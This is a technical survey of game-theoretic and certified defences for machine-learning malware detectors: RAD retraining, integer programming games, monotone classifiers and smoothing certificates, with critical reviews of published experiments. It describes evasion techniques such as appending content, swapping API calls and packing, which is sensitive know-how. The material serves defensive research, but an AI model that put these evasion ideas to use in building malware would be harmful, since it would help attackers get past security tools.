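Most defenders want a single detector. In 2016, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen introduced RAD, a loop that attacks the detector, adds the evasions to the training data and retrains. Li and Vorobeychik developed it further in 2018, and Tong and colleagues used the same loop to harden their PDF detectors. RAD never discards a vector, and it stops when the oracle returns only vectors already in the data, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many feature vectors. In the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

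The evader's list grows as it does in the double oracle method, but the defender keeps only the latest detector and weights all past evasions equally. The double oracle method would instead compute equilibrium probabilities.

RAD comes with a guarantee. Let Nᵢ be the set of vectors collected for malicious file i, including the original xᵢ, and let O(w, xᵢ) be the oracle's reply to detector w. The final training loss of the last detector w̄ is

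T(w̄) = Σⱼ ℓ(w̄, φ(bⱼ), 0) + Σᵢ Σ_{x ∈ Nᵢ} ℓ(w̄, x, 1) + δ‖w̄‖

and the adversarial loss of any detector w is

L_A(w) = Σⱼ ℓ(w, φ(bⱼ), 0) + Σᵢ ℓ(w, O(w, xᵢ), 1) + δ‖w‖

The last round produced nothing new, so O(w̄, xᵢ) is in Nᵢ for every file. The inner sum over Nᵢ therefore includes the loss on the oracle's reply. The other terms in that sum can't be negative, and dropping them can only make the total smaller. Hence

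T(w̄) ≥ L_A(w̄) ≥ min over w of L_A(w)

The final training loss is at least the optimal adversarial loss. It is also an upper bound on the returned detector's adversarial loss, which is more useful in practice. The argument does not require w̄ to minimise the training loss, so it also applies to a neural network whose training stopped at a mediocre solution.

Li and Vorobeychik warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes or reweights the added vectors to restore the original balance between malicious and harmless files. A removed vector may be the one the evader would use.

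An upper bound can be far from the quantity it bounds. Suppose a detector has one setting w between 0 and 1, and there is one malicious file. The detector's loss is 1 − w on the vector from edit A, 0.9w on the vector from edit B, and 0 on the unedited file. The detector starts at w = 0, so the evader uses A, and retraining moves the detector to w = 1. The evader then switches to B. The training loss on both vectors is now (1 − w) + 0.9w = 1 − 0.1w, which is still smallest at w = 1. The evader chooses B again, so RAD stops with an adversarial loss of 0.9. The best setting is w = 0.526, where both edits cause a loss of 0.474.

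RAD fails here because it minimises the sum of the losses on past evasions. If the defender instead minimised the largest loss among each file's listed vectors, the second retraining would give w = 0.526, the evader's best replies would already be on the list, and the method would stop. In a zero-sum game with an exact oracle, this version always stops at an optimal detector, because the largest loss over the listed vectors is never more than the largest loss over the full set, and the two are equal when the method stops. RAD's sum has the advantage that any learning algorithm can minimise it without modification, so RAD can handle thousands of features, while the exact mixed-integer program can handle only dozens.

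The guarantee also depends on the oracle. If real evaders find more damaging vectors than O does, then L_A is the loss against the wrong evader, and T(w̄) may be lower than the real loss. Li and Vorobeychik address this for their local search with random restarts. Let p_L be the probability that a search with L restarts misses the best reply, and let B be the number of malicious files. If the training loss is at least as large as the 0–1 loss, then with probability at least 1 − p the optimal number of errors (plus the regulariser) exceeds the final training loss by at most

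B·p_L + ½(√(log² p − 8B·p_L·log p) − log p)

This allowance is about 19 files when there are 1,000 malicious files, the search misses the best reply 1 per cent of the time, and p = 0.05.

The calculation treats the misses in the last round as independent random events. But RAD stops only when the search finds nothing new, so it is more likely to stop in a round with many misses than in a typical one. If the search never considers some kind of edit, the probability of missing it is 1, and restarts don't help. The PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on EvadeML's variants had this problem, and most of them failed completely against a different attack.

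### Integer programming games

Short rules can define a very long list of strategies. *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, 2020) studies games in which each player's strategies are the points of a polytope (a region bounded by linear inequalities) where some or all coordinates are whole numbers.

An evader's options often fit this description. Let xⱼ be 1 if the evader makes edit j and 0 if not. If edit j uses cⱼ of a budget of 3, then Σ cⱼxⱼ ≤ 3. If edits 1 and 2 together break the program, then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and if edit 4 only works after edit 3, then x₄ ≤ x₃. Four PDF features that mark successive steps along one path need three inequalities like the last one. A file that can receive any subset of 22,661 additional API calls needs 22,661 variables instead of 2^22,661 columns.

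Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice passes a test against every possible reply. Here the choice is a pair of strategies, and the replies are all the deviations from it.

The hardness proof relies on a player who controls a variable with no upper limit. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso build a two-player game from a puzzle, which is to decide whether a range contains a whole number that no selection from a given list of whole numbers adds up to. For the range from 3 to 4, the list 3 and 5 gives the answer yes, because no selection adds up to 4, and the list 3 and 4 gives the answer no. If such a number exists, the game has an equilibrium. If not, the player always gains by increasing the unlimited variable, so the game has no equilibrium.

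In practice, limits on file size leave evaders with finitely many possible edits. A game with finitely many strategies always has a mixed equilibrium, but finding it can still be hard. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso show that the search is PPAD-hard for general-sum games, even when all variables are binary. PPAD contains problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. In a zero-sum game with a short list of strategies, a linear programme finds an equilibrium quickly. But if the strategies are defined only by inequalities, computing even a single best response can mean solving a knapsack problem.

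Dropping the whole-number requirement doesn't give a usable approximation. In one of the paper's examples, a player can't take an item worth 100 because it uses 2 units of a budget of 1, and the game has at least two pure equilibria. In the relaxed game, the player always takes half of the item, and neither of these remains an equilibrium. In another example, the relaxation adds an equilibrium that the original game lacks.

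### Growing the game or cutting it down

The sample generation method of Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso extends the double oracle idea to general-sum games with any number of players. It solves a game with a few sampled strategies and then computes best responses by integer programming. If some player can gain more than ε by deviating, the method adds that player's new strategy and solves the larger game. It stops when no player can gain more than ε, rather than by comparing bounds on the game value, because a general-sum game has no single value.

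This test makes the stopping point reliable. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deviating while the others keep their strategies, and computing an exact best response for each player checks that. In the Stackelberg problem, by contrast, constraint generation could settle on the wrong detector because the list lacked the evader's preferred reply to another detector.

If all variables are bounded integers, the method ends with an exact equilibrium because there are only finitely many strategies to add. A detector with real-valued weights has infinitely many strategies, but the method still reaches an ε-equilibrium in finitely many steps if the weights are bounded and moving a strategy by a distance r changes the payoff by at most K·r. A new strategy that gains more than ε must then lie more than ε/K away from every strategy already on the list, and only finitely many such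 points fit into a bounded set. A linear detector's logistic loss meets the condition on payoffs when the weights are bounded, but the 0–1 loss doesn't because it jumps between 0 and 1.

Without ε, the method may never stop. In the paper's example, each of two players does best by choosing half of the other's number, so the only equilibrium is zero for both. Starting from 10, the method halves one number per round and never reaches zero, but with ε set to one millionth it stops after 14 rounds.

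Cutting-plane methods instead start with too many strategies and then remove the excess. In the earlier example of one and a half edits, the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 excludes the fractional choice (1, ½) but keeps every real option. The remaining fractional points, such as (½, ½), are averages of real options. If the payoff is linear in the evader's variables, (½, ½) has the same payoff as a coin flip between the two edits, so an equilibrium of the trimmed game gives a mixed equilibrium of the real one.

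*Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) describes Cut-and-Play, an algorithm that builds on this equivalence and approximates each player's set of strategies from outside. The survey also covers Zero Regrets, which uses cuts to search for the best pure equilibrium. Whenever a candidate pair of strategies leaves one player with a profitable deviation, the algorithm adds an inequality that excludes the pair and that every pure equilibrium satisfies. A detection game often has no pure equilibrium, and Zero Regrets could then at most prove that none exists.

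An exact solver must also be able to output its answer exactly, which is possible for a fraction but not, in general, for an irrational number. In *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?*, Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2026) asked when games with rational data have equilibria made of rational numbers. They considered players who control both whole-number and continuous variables and whose costs are linear or quadratic. If each player's cost is linear in its own variables and no player's constraints depend on the others, the game has a rational equilibrium whenever it has any equilibrium. For every other class they studied, they found a game whose only equilibrium is irrational, including one in which a player's variable equals 2 − 2√2.

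A two-player game with a finite list of detectors and edits and rational payoffs always has a mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, such as 3/8 and 5/8. But a defender who trains with a squared penalty on the weights has an objective that is quadratic in its own variables. Such a game may have no exact equilibrium that a solver can return, so an epsilon-equilibrium is the sensible target.

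Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2023 survey reports a test on malware detectors. The sample generation experiments covered a knapsack game, production planning and kidney exchange between countries. The closest application in the survey by Carvalho and colleagues is a model of cyberattacks on cloud networks. For a detection game, the mixed-integer attack on tree ensembles already provides an exact best-response oracle for the evader over feature vectors. The defender's best response is harder to compute, since choosing the best ensemble is a much larger optimisation problem than evading one.

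### A random forest and one attack tool

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková and colleagues tested repeated best responses on Windows malware. They trained separate random forests on EMBER features for three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat, using only 250 malicious and 250 benign samples per family. The evader was MAB-malware, a tool that learns by trial and error which of its function-preserving edits tend to work, then drops any that weren't needed to evade detection.

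The loop is essentially RAD. Each round attacks the current forest with every malicious training file, adds the successful evasions to the data and trains a new forest on all of it. The table shows the percentage of malicious test files that evaded each version.

| Family | No retraining | One retraining | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.36 | 45.28 | 1.89 |
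| DCRat | 96.00 | 90.00 | 0 |

One round of retraining nearly solved the problem for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. (The paper's text describes the DCRat result as a slight increase, but its figures show a fall from 96 to 90 per cent.) Retraining repeatedly is therefore clearly better than the common practice of retraining once. Accuracy on unaltered files didn't fall, and for Strab it rose from 90 to 98 per cent.

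The percentages correspond to about 50 malicious test files per family, so 1.89 per cent is one file out of 53. The paper's average of 3,118 queries per successful attack on the final Strab forest comes from that one file. Finding no evasions among 48 files, the apparent size of the Mokes test set, is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6 per cent. A similarly small benign test set can't show whether the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent. False alarms are a concern because retraining adds only malicious vectors. If the training data were initially balanced, the last DCRat forest was trained on about four malicious vectors for each benign one.

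Jurečková and colleagues conclude that the loop reached an ε-Nash equilibrium for all three families, and that the remaining 1.89 per cent is the best robustness achievable with these features and this type of model. They give no value for ε. Their criterion is that further rounds no longer reduce the evasion rate much, which doesn't limit what another evader could gain. When the evader is a heuristic tool, this criterion can show at most an equilibrium relative to that tool. They describe the attacker as fully informed and the test as a worst case, but a trial-and-error search with a fixed set of edits and a limited budget may not find the worst case, even with full information.

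Their own count of new evasions per round makes even the weaker claim uncertain.

| Family | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 130 | 139 | 5 | 4 | |
| Strab | 128 | 118 | 25 | 99 | 1 |
| DCRat | 155 | 155 | 155 | | |

The loop is supposed to end when the tool finds no new evasions, yet the last rounds listed still have 4, 1 and 155. For DCRat, 155 is a full batch, so the tool was still evading the forest with every training file it attacked. The paper may have left out a final round with no evasions, since its text says that the Mokes count fell to 0 and that the tool's success with DCRat collapsed. But the text also says evasions reached zero in the fourth round for Mokes and the third for DCRat, which contradicts the counts. RAD's guarantee requires a last round without new evasions, and the published counts don't include one.

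In the Strab row, the count fell to 25 in the third round and then rose to 99, so a defender who had stopped at 25 would have deployed a forest with many undiscovered evasions.

The same tool supplied the training data and attacked the final forests. Attacking them with a second tool would have been a much stronger test. Each forest also had to recognise only one family, and the authors chose the three families because MAB-malware had already been very successful on them. That choice makes the drop in evasion more impressive, but the experiments don't show how a detector that must cover thousands of families would perform. The authors plan to try other types of model and more families.

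### Payoffs that nobody measured

The double oracle method also needs the payoff of every listed detector against every listed edit. If editing and checking one file took 45 seconds, as generating an example did with AIMED, estimating a single payoff from 1,000 files would take 12.5 hours. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) addresses the same problem in network defence, where each payoff requires many simulator runs. It simulates only some of the payoffs and predicts the rest with a model.

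The usual guarantee for a game with estimated payoffs says that its equilibrium is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true game, where τ is the largest error in any entry. Lanier and colleagues replace the largest error with an average weighted by the opponent's equilibrium strategy. A player can regret its mixture only if the estimates undervalue a deviation or overvalue the strategies in the mixture, and both depend only on what the opponent actually plays. It is therefore enough to simulate every strategy against the strategies that the opponent uses at equilibrium. With n_D and n_A listed strategies, of which the players use s_D and s_A, this takes

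n_D·s_A + n_A·s_D − s_D·s_A

entries. In the game with three detectors and four edits, the equilibrium uses two of each, so 10 of the 12 entries matter. The other two are the results of detector 3 against edits C and D, and errors in them do no harm.

Errors elsewhere can do great harm. Suppose the defender has never tested edit D against detector 2, and the model predicts that 40 per cent of files get through when the true figure is 90. The solution stays the same, and D appears to get 32.5 per cent of files past the defender's mixture but actually gets about 64 per cent through. A better model can't rule out such cases. Lanier and colleagues prove that a method may never simulate the entry that matters if it chooses what to simulate without randomness, using only descriptions of the strategies and earlier results. This is because two strategies can have the same description but very different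 payoffs. Their method therefore spends part of its budget on randomly chosen entries.

They also give a cautious check that sets every untested payoff of a deviation to the maximum instead of predicting it. In the example, this assumes that D always beats detector 2, so it would get 70 per cent past the mixture. The defender therefore can't rely on the computed 37.5 per cent until somebody tests D against detector 2. The check still requires measured payoffs for all pairs of strategies that the equilibrium uses.

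On a synthetic game whose equilibrium used two strategies per player, the method reached an exploitability (the most either player could gain by deviating, as a fraction of the payoff range) of 0.024 after twelve rounds. Simulating every payoff entry gave 0.036 and took three times as many simulator runs, though the difference in exploitability was not statistically significant. On a game whose equilibrium used twelve strategies per player, 82 per cent of the payoff entries mattered, and simulating all of them gave a lower exploitability than the method did, 0.045 against 0.082. The savings therefore depend on the equilibrium using few strategies, and they would be much smaller in a malware game where the evader needs many different edits to stay unpredictable.

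On the two network simulators, Lanier and colleagues could measure exploitability only within a fixed pool of six or seven strategies per player. By this measure, their method did best at the smallest budgets. But a strategy outside the pool has no entry to simulate or predict, so neither the measurement nor the error bounds cover attacks that the oracle never produced.

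## Detectors that make added content useless to the evader

The double oracle method and its relatives depend on a search that may overlook an edit. A defender can avoid this search by using only detectors against which the evader's best reply is obvious. Monotone detectors qualify if edits can only switch features on, because their malware score never falls when a feature goes from 0 to 1. But these detectors must ignore evidence that a program is harmless, which lowers their accuracy. Smoothing keeps that evidence but guarantees a verdict only against edits up to a certain size.

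### Why adding features stops helping

Take a linear detector with score w·x and no negative weights. Let x be the vector of a malicious file and x′ its vector after some additions. Every feature that was 1 is still 1, so each difference x′ⱼ − xⱼ is 0 or 1, and

w·x′ − w·x = Σⱼ wⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0

No addition lowers the score, so leaving the file unchanged is a best response. The same holds for any monotone detector f, linear or not, because f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ has all the features of x.

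Suppose also that the loss on a malicious file never rises as its score rises, which is true of the logistic, hinge and 0–1 losses. Then the worst edit for each file is no edit, and the minimax problem becomes

min over w ≥ 0 of Σᵢ ℓ(w, φ(zᵢ), 1) + Σⱼ ℓ(w, φ(bⱼ), 0)

The detector is trained on unedited files in the ordinary way, except that its weights cannot be negative. Training no longer has to consider the 2^22,661 feature vectors that an evader could produce by adding API calls. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) enforced the constraint by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step.

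When the defender may use only monotone detectors, the trained detector and the unedited files form a pure Nash equilibrium. The defender can't do better by randomising, because the evader replies to every monotone detector in the same way. A mixture's loss is therefore the average of its members' losses, and the best member does at least as well.

If every combination of additions leaves the program working, the defender can use only monotone detectors without doing worse. The defender can turn any detector D into a stricter one that raises an alarm on a feature vector x exactly when D raises an alarm on x and on every vector that adds features to x. The stricter detector is monotone, because adding features to x leaves fewer vectors to check. It catches exactly the malware that D catches under attack, and it never flags a harmless program that D would pass. If D is randomised, the defender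 can use the lowest alarm probability over all additions as a monotone score and draw the alarm threshold at random. In practice, the stricter detector may be too hard to compute or learn.

Restricting the defender to monotone detectors can leave the defender worse off when some combinations of edits break the program. In the first section's example, the evader could add an import or benign text but not both. A monotone detector that catches the unedited file must flag every program with the first feature, and under the example's assumptions the defender couldn't tolerate those false alarms. The defender stopped half the attacks by randomising between the text detector and the import detector, neither of which is monotone.

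### The price in accuracy

If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector that catches the malware must also flag the harmless program. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found such a harmless program for 32 per cent of the malware in their Android collection when the detector read 10,000 features. The share fell to 14 per cent with 100,000 features and to 3 per cent with every extracted string.

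Early tests of non-negative detectors showed both a benefit and a drawback. Fleshman and colleagues trained on two million Windows files and compared ordinary and non-negative versions of MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and of a linear model over short byte sequences.

| Detector | Accuracy | Malware caught | Evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
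| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

If about half the test files were malicious, as the published figures suggest, all four detectors had false alarm rates of 8 to 9 per cent. The main drawback of the constraint was therefore more missed malware.

The 0.6 per cent should have been zero, because with non-negative weights an evader cannot lower the score by switching features on. But appending content to a file also switched features off. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, and the network had learned to treat this padding as weak evidence of malware, probably because the malware in the training data was smaller on average than the harmless software. Appended content replaced some of the padding, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

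Monotone detectors had varied results in other studies. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* trained monotone tree ensembles that averaged 99 per cent accuracy with a false alarm rate under 2 per cent. On the same small collection, an ordinary neural network reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with a false alarm rate of 0.07 per cent. According to the same paper, an earlier monotone detector, built by Incer and colleagues in 2018, caught only 62 per cent of malware when tested over time on more than 1.1 million Windows programs.

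Herzog and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and updated them monthly with labels for 400 uncertain apps. The test covered July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. The last column shows the share of malware caught by the ordinary detector that got past it after an attacker who knew the model inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

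| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Neural network on 10,000 features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| Network with max pooling | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

No attack evaded any of the monotone versions. The attacks used precomputed feature changes instead of rebuilt apps, but this hardly matters for the monotone detectors because their resistance to additions is proven.

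The monotone version in the last row is MalSets. It converts each feature string into a list of 200 numbers, keeps the largest value in each position across the whole app, and adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. An added string can raise a maximum but never lower one, so the network that processes individual strings needs no constraint. The lack of a constraint there is probably one reason why MalSets lost only a fifth of its F1 score. Another is that it can process strings that were not in its training data, which matters because 85 per cent of the distinct strings in the test period were new.

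Constraining only the last layer of the ordinary neural network reduced F1 to 17.5. The strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

Labelling evasive apps and retraining on them helped the unconstrained max-pooling network, but not enough to overtake MalSets. The network's F1 score under attack was 36.7, or 30.3 when the attacker also kept the apps from being selected for labelling, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

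### Robustness by design of the feature map

The padding problem shows that a monotone score is only half of the requirement. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, stated the whole condition in terms of programs. Write P ⪯ P′ if the permitted edits can turn program P into P′. A feature map φ is monotone if P ⪯ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature. If the classifier f is monotone as well, then

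f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

and no permitted edit can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. The size of the edit is irrelevant.

They also proved a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The detector's own verdict can serve as the only new feature, since permitted edits can't change it from 1 to 0 and a classifier that repeats it is monotone. So looking for monotone features rules out no robust detector, but the result gives little help in finding those features.

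An evader can reduce many standard features by adding content. For example, EMBER's byte histogram records the proportion of each byte value, and adding other bytes lowers that proportion. Gimenez and colleagues instead chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs that somebody has removed a digital signature.

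They ran eight automated attacks, with a limit of 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had caught. The table shows the share of files that none of the attacks got past the detector, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50 per cent is no better than guessing and 100 per cent is perfect.

| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER |
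|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

On EMBER, the monotone trees were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, so the constraint did not help without a monotone feature map. On the 40 features, the monotone models had a robustness guarantee but separated malware from harmless software poorly. Gimenez and colleagues preferred the random forest on these features. Only three of the 200 files evaded it, but that figure comes from eight time-limited searches, and a stronger attack might do better.

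### Edits that remove, rename or hide features

With non-negative weights, removing a feature can only help the evader. If each file has a known list of removable features that the evader can delete in any combination, deleting all of them gives the smallest vector the evader can reach, which is the best response to every monotone detector. The defender can train on these stripped vectors, one per file, which still contain the conserved features. If deleting everything on the list would break the program, training on the stripped vector is just more cautious than necessary. The method fails if the list is incomplete. Herzog and colleagues left removal and obfuscation out of their threat model.

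Renaming brings back the combinatorial problem. Suppose a detector gives one API call a weight of 3 and an equivalent call a weight of 1. Swapping the first call for the second changes a file's vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and lowers its score from 3 to 1. Neither vector includes the other's feature, so the evader's best choice depends on the weights again, and the defender has to consider both vectors.

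Gimenez and colleagues tried to learn features that such swaps can't decrease. Their system, ERDALT, puts a linear layer L in front of a monotone network. Training pushes L towards L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known change δ that an edit makes to the feature vector. If L meets this condition, a series of edits with changes δ₁, …, δₙ alters L's output by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ), which can't be negative. For example, if the features count how often a program uses each call, a swap subtracts one from the first call's count and adds one to the second's, so the sum of the two counts stays the same.

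This trick fails with yes-or-no features. If a program already contains both calls, replacing the first with the second switches one flag off and none on. A linear layer that must also allow for added calls would have to ignore both flags. A merged flag, like those Li and Vorobeychik used for equivalent words, stays the same after the swap, but a linear layer can't compute it.

ERDALT learned from 1,033 evasive examples and reached an AUC of 93.0 per cent on EMBER features, and 96 per cent of the test files resisted evasion. Ordinary adversarial training produced about the same resistance, and its AUC with a random forest was 97.6 per cent. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the training data include every change an evader can make and the training satisfies every constraint.

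Malware authors can defeat monotone detectors more completely by hiding features. They often pack a program, compressing or encrypting it so that its contents appear only when it runs. A static detector never reads the suspicious features. Fleshman and colleagues did not try to defend against packing and pointed to dynamic analysis as the usual remedy.

### What a certificate tells the defender

A certificate guarantees that a detector's verdict on a particular file stays the same under every edit in a stated set, such as all changes to at most 100 bytes. If the detector flags a share A of malicious files with certificates that cover every edit available to the evader, the evader can get at most a share 1 − A of the malicious files past the detector.

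This bound doesn't require finding a best response or an equilibrium, and it holds whether or not the game is zero-sum. It may be loose, since a file without a certificate isn't necessarily evadable. An actual attack gives a bound from the other side, and the worst case lies between the two.

The methods below get their certificates from smoothing. They classify many partial copies of a file and combine the results, so an edit that affects only a few copies can't change the outcome.

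### Votes over chunks

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) cut each file into chunks of z bytes, classified each chunk separately and took a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. A contiguous block of p bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the evader overwrites existing bytes, each affected chunk can take a vote from the malicious side and give it to the benign side. The verdict is safe if malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ. Inserted content adds benign votes without removing malicious ones, so a lead of Δ is enough.

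For example, if a file has 40 chunks of 512 bytes, with 32 malicious and 8 benign votes, malicious leads by 24 votes. The verdict is then certified against a single insertion of up to 11,776 bytes or a single overwritten block of up to 5,632 bytes.

Inserting content in the middle of a file would normally shift everything after it into different chunks. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding every section of the program to a whole number of chunks before classification. Without the padding, an appended payload could also fill up the file's last chunk and flip its vote, and a lead of Δ could then be one vote short.

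They tested Windows programs of up to one megabyte. With 1,024-byte chunks, their best-certified network classified 96.46 per cent of unaltered files correctly, compared with 96.71 per cent for the same architecture without voting. The table gives the voting network's certified accuracy, the share of files it classifies correctly and with a certificate.

| Edit size, as a share of the file | Inserted content | Overwritten content |
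|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.50% | 93.78% |
| 20% | 94.46% | 89.22% |
| 30% | 92.86% | 80.87% |
| 40% | 89.92% | 65.75% |
| 50% | 87.50% | 0% |
| 90% | 48.04% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the voting rule, because inserting as many bytes as the file contains can add as many benign votes as there are chunks, enough to match even a unanimous malicious vote.

Gibert and colleagues also combined several kinds of edit, including 10,000 appended bytes, into one attack on 500 malicious files. A MalConv detector with 512-byte chunks caught 96.8 per cent of the files before the attack and 85.2 per cent after it. It was certified to catch at least 81.6 per cent under any attack of that kind and size, so the strongest such attack would get between 14.8 and 18.4 per cent of the files through. The plain MalConv detector caught 33 per cent after the attack.

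The certificate covers a few contiguous blocks. Many small edits scattered through the code could touch most of the chunks with very few bytes.

### Random deletion of bytes

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness up to a limit on edit distance, the number of single bytes an evader inserts, deletes or replaces anywhere in the file. Its detector makes random copies of a file by deleting each byte with probability p, classifies the copies, and flags the file if the share of malicious verdicts exceeds a threshold ν, normally ½. Because the final verdict depends on the overall share, it is nearly deterministic, unlike the verdicts of the randomised detectors in the equilibrium mixtures.

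Suppose the base classifier calls a random copy malicious with probability μ, and the evader inserts r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the result is distributed like a copy of the original file. The edited file therefore gets a malicious verdict with probability at least pʳμ. If the evader replaces r bytes instead, the probability is at least μ − (1 − pʳ), because the copies can differ only when at least one replaced byte survives. Huang and colleagues prove that this second bound also covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. The certified distance is the largest whole number r for which

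μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ν

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.9, that is 101 bytes. μ can't be computed exactly, so the method estimates it from about a thousand copies, and the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

Even if the base classifier labels every copy malicious, the certified distance can't exceed log ν / log p, which is 138 bytes for p = 0.995 and ν = ½. Huang and colleagues measured a median of 137, so the typical file was already near this limit. A better base classifier can't raise the limit, and deleting more bytes would raise it but lower accuracy.

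| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91 per cent. Accuracy fell more on a second collection, from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent at 99 per cent deletion.

Lowering the threshold for flagging malware extends the certificates for malicious files, where they matter most. Huang and colleagues reached a median certificate of 582 bytes for these files without losing accuracy. By the formula, that median corresponds to flagging a file once about 5 per cent of its copies look malicious.

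### Accuracy against size

Smoothing usually reduces accuracy less than monotonicity does. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two on the same data in *DRSM*. Accuracy was 98.61 per cent for plain MalConv, 98.18 per cent for a version that votes over windows of bytes, and 88.36 per cent for the non-negative version. The voting version had a certified accuracy of up to 53.97 per cent, depending on the size of the edit.

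That comparison may be somewhat unfair to non-negative weights. Gibert and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, and they found a faulty output layer in a publicly available non-negative MalConv. The layer used softmax, which weighs a malicious output against a benign one. Added content can raise the benign output, so an evader can still change the verdict by adding content, despite the non-negative weights.

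Monotone detectors have a clear advantage against additions larger than the certified size, because their guarantee has no size limit. Gibert and colleagues found that detection dropped sharply once the inserted code was as large as the original file. Random deletion has an even lower limit. Certifying 10,000 inserted bytes with the usual threshold would require deleting about 99.993 per cent of each file, leaving about 69 bytes of a one-megabyte program.

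Smoothed detectors can still resist attacks beyond the certified distance. Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks with no limit on their size, and random deletion had a lower evasion rate than ordinary MalConv against four of them. Gibert and colleagues found random deletion much weaker than chunk voting, but they report deleting only 3 per cent of the bytes. If that figure is right, their version had a certified distance of zero, and the comparison is weak evidence about Huang and colleagues' detector.

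When an evader removes or replaces bytes, smoothing has the advantage instead, because it covers those edits up to the certified size and monotone detectors don't cover them at all.

A defender could also make chunk voting monotone by raising an alarm whenever the number of chunks classified as malicious reaches a fixed threshold. With the sections padded as before, inserted content can't reduce that number, so the size limit on insertions disappears. But some chunks of harmless programs are also classified as malicious. If each chunk of a harmless program has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, a program with 1,000 chunks has ten flagged chunks on average. A threshold high enough to tolerate these errors would miss any malware with fewer flagged chunks than the threshold.
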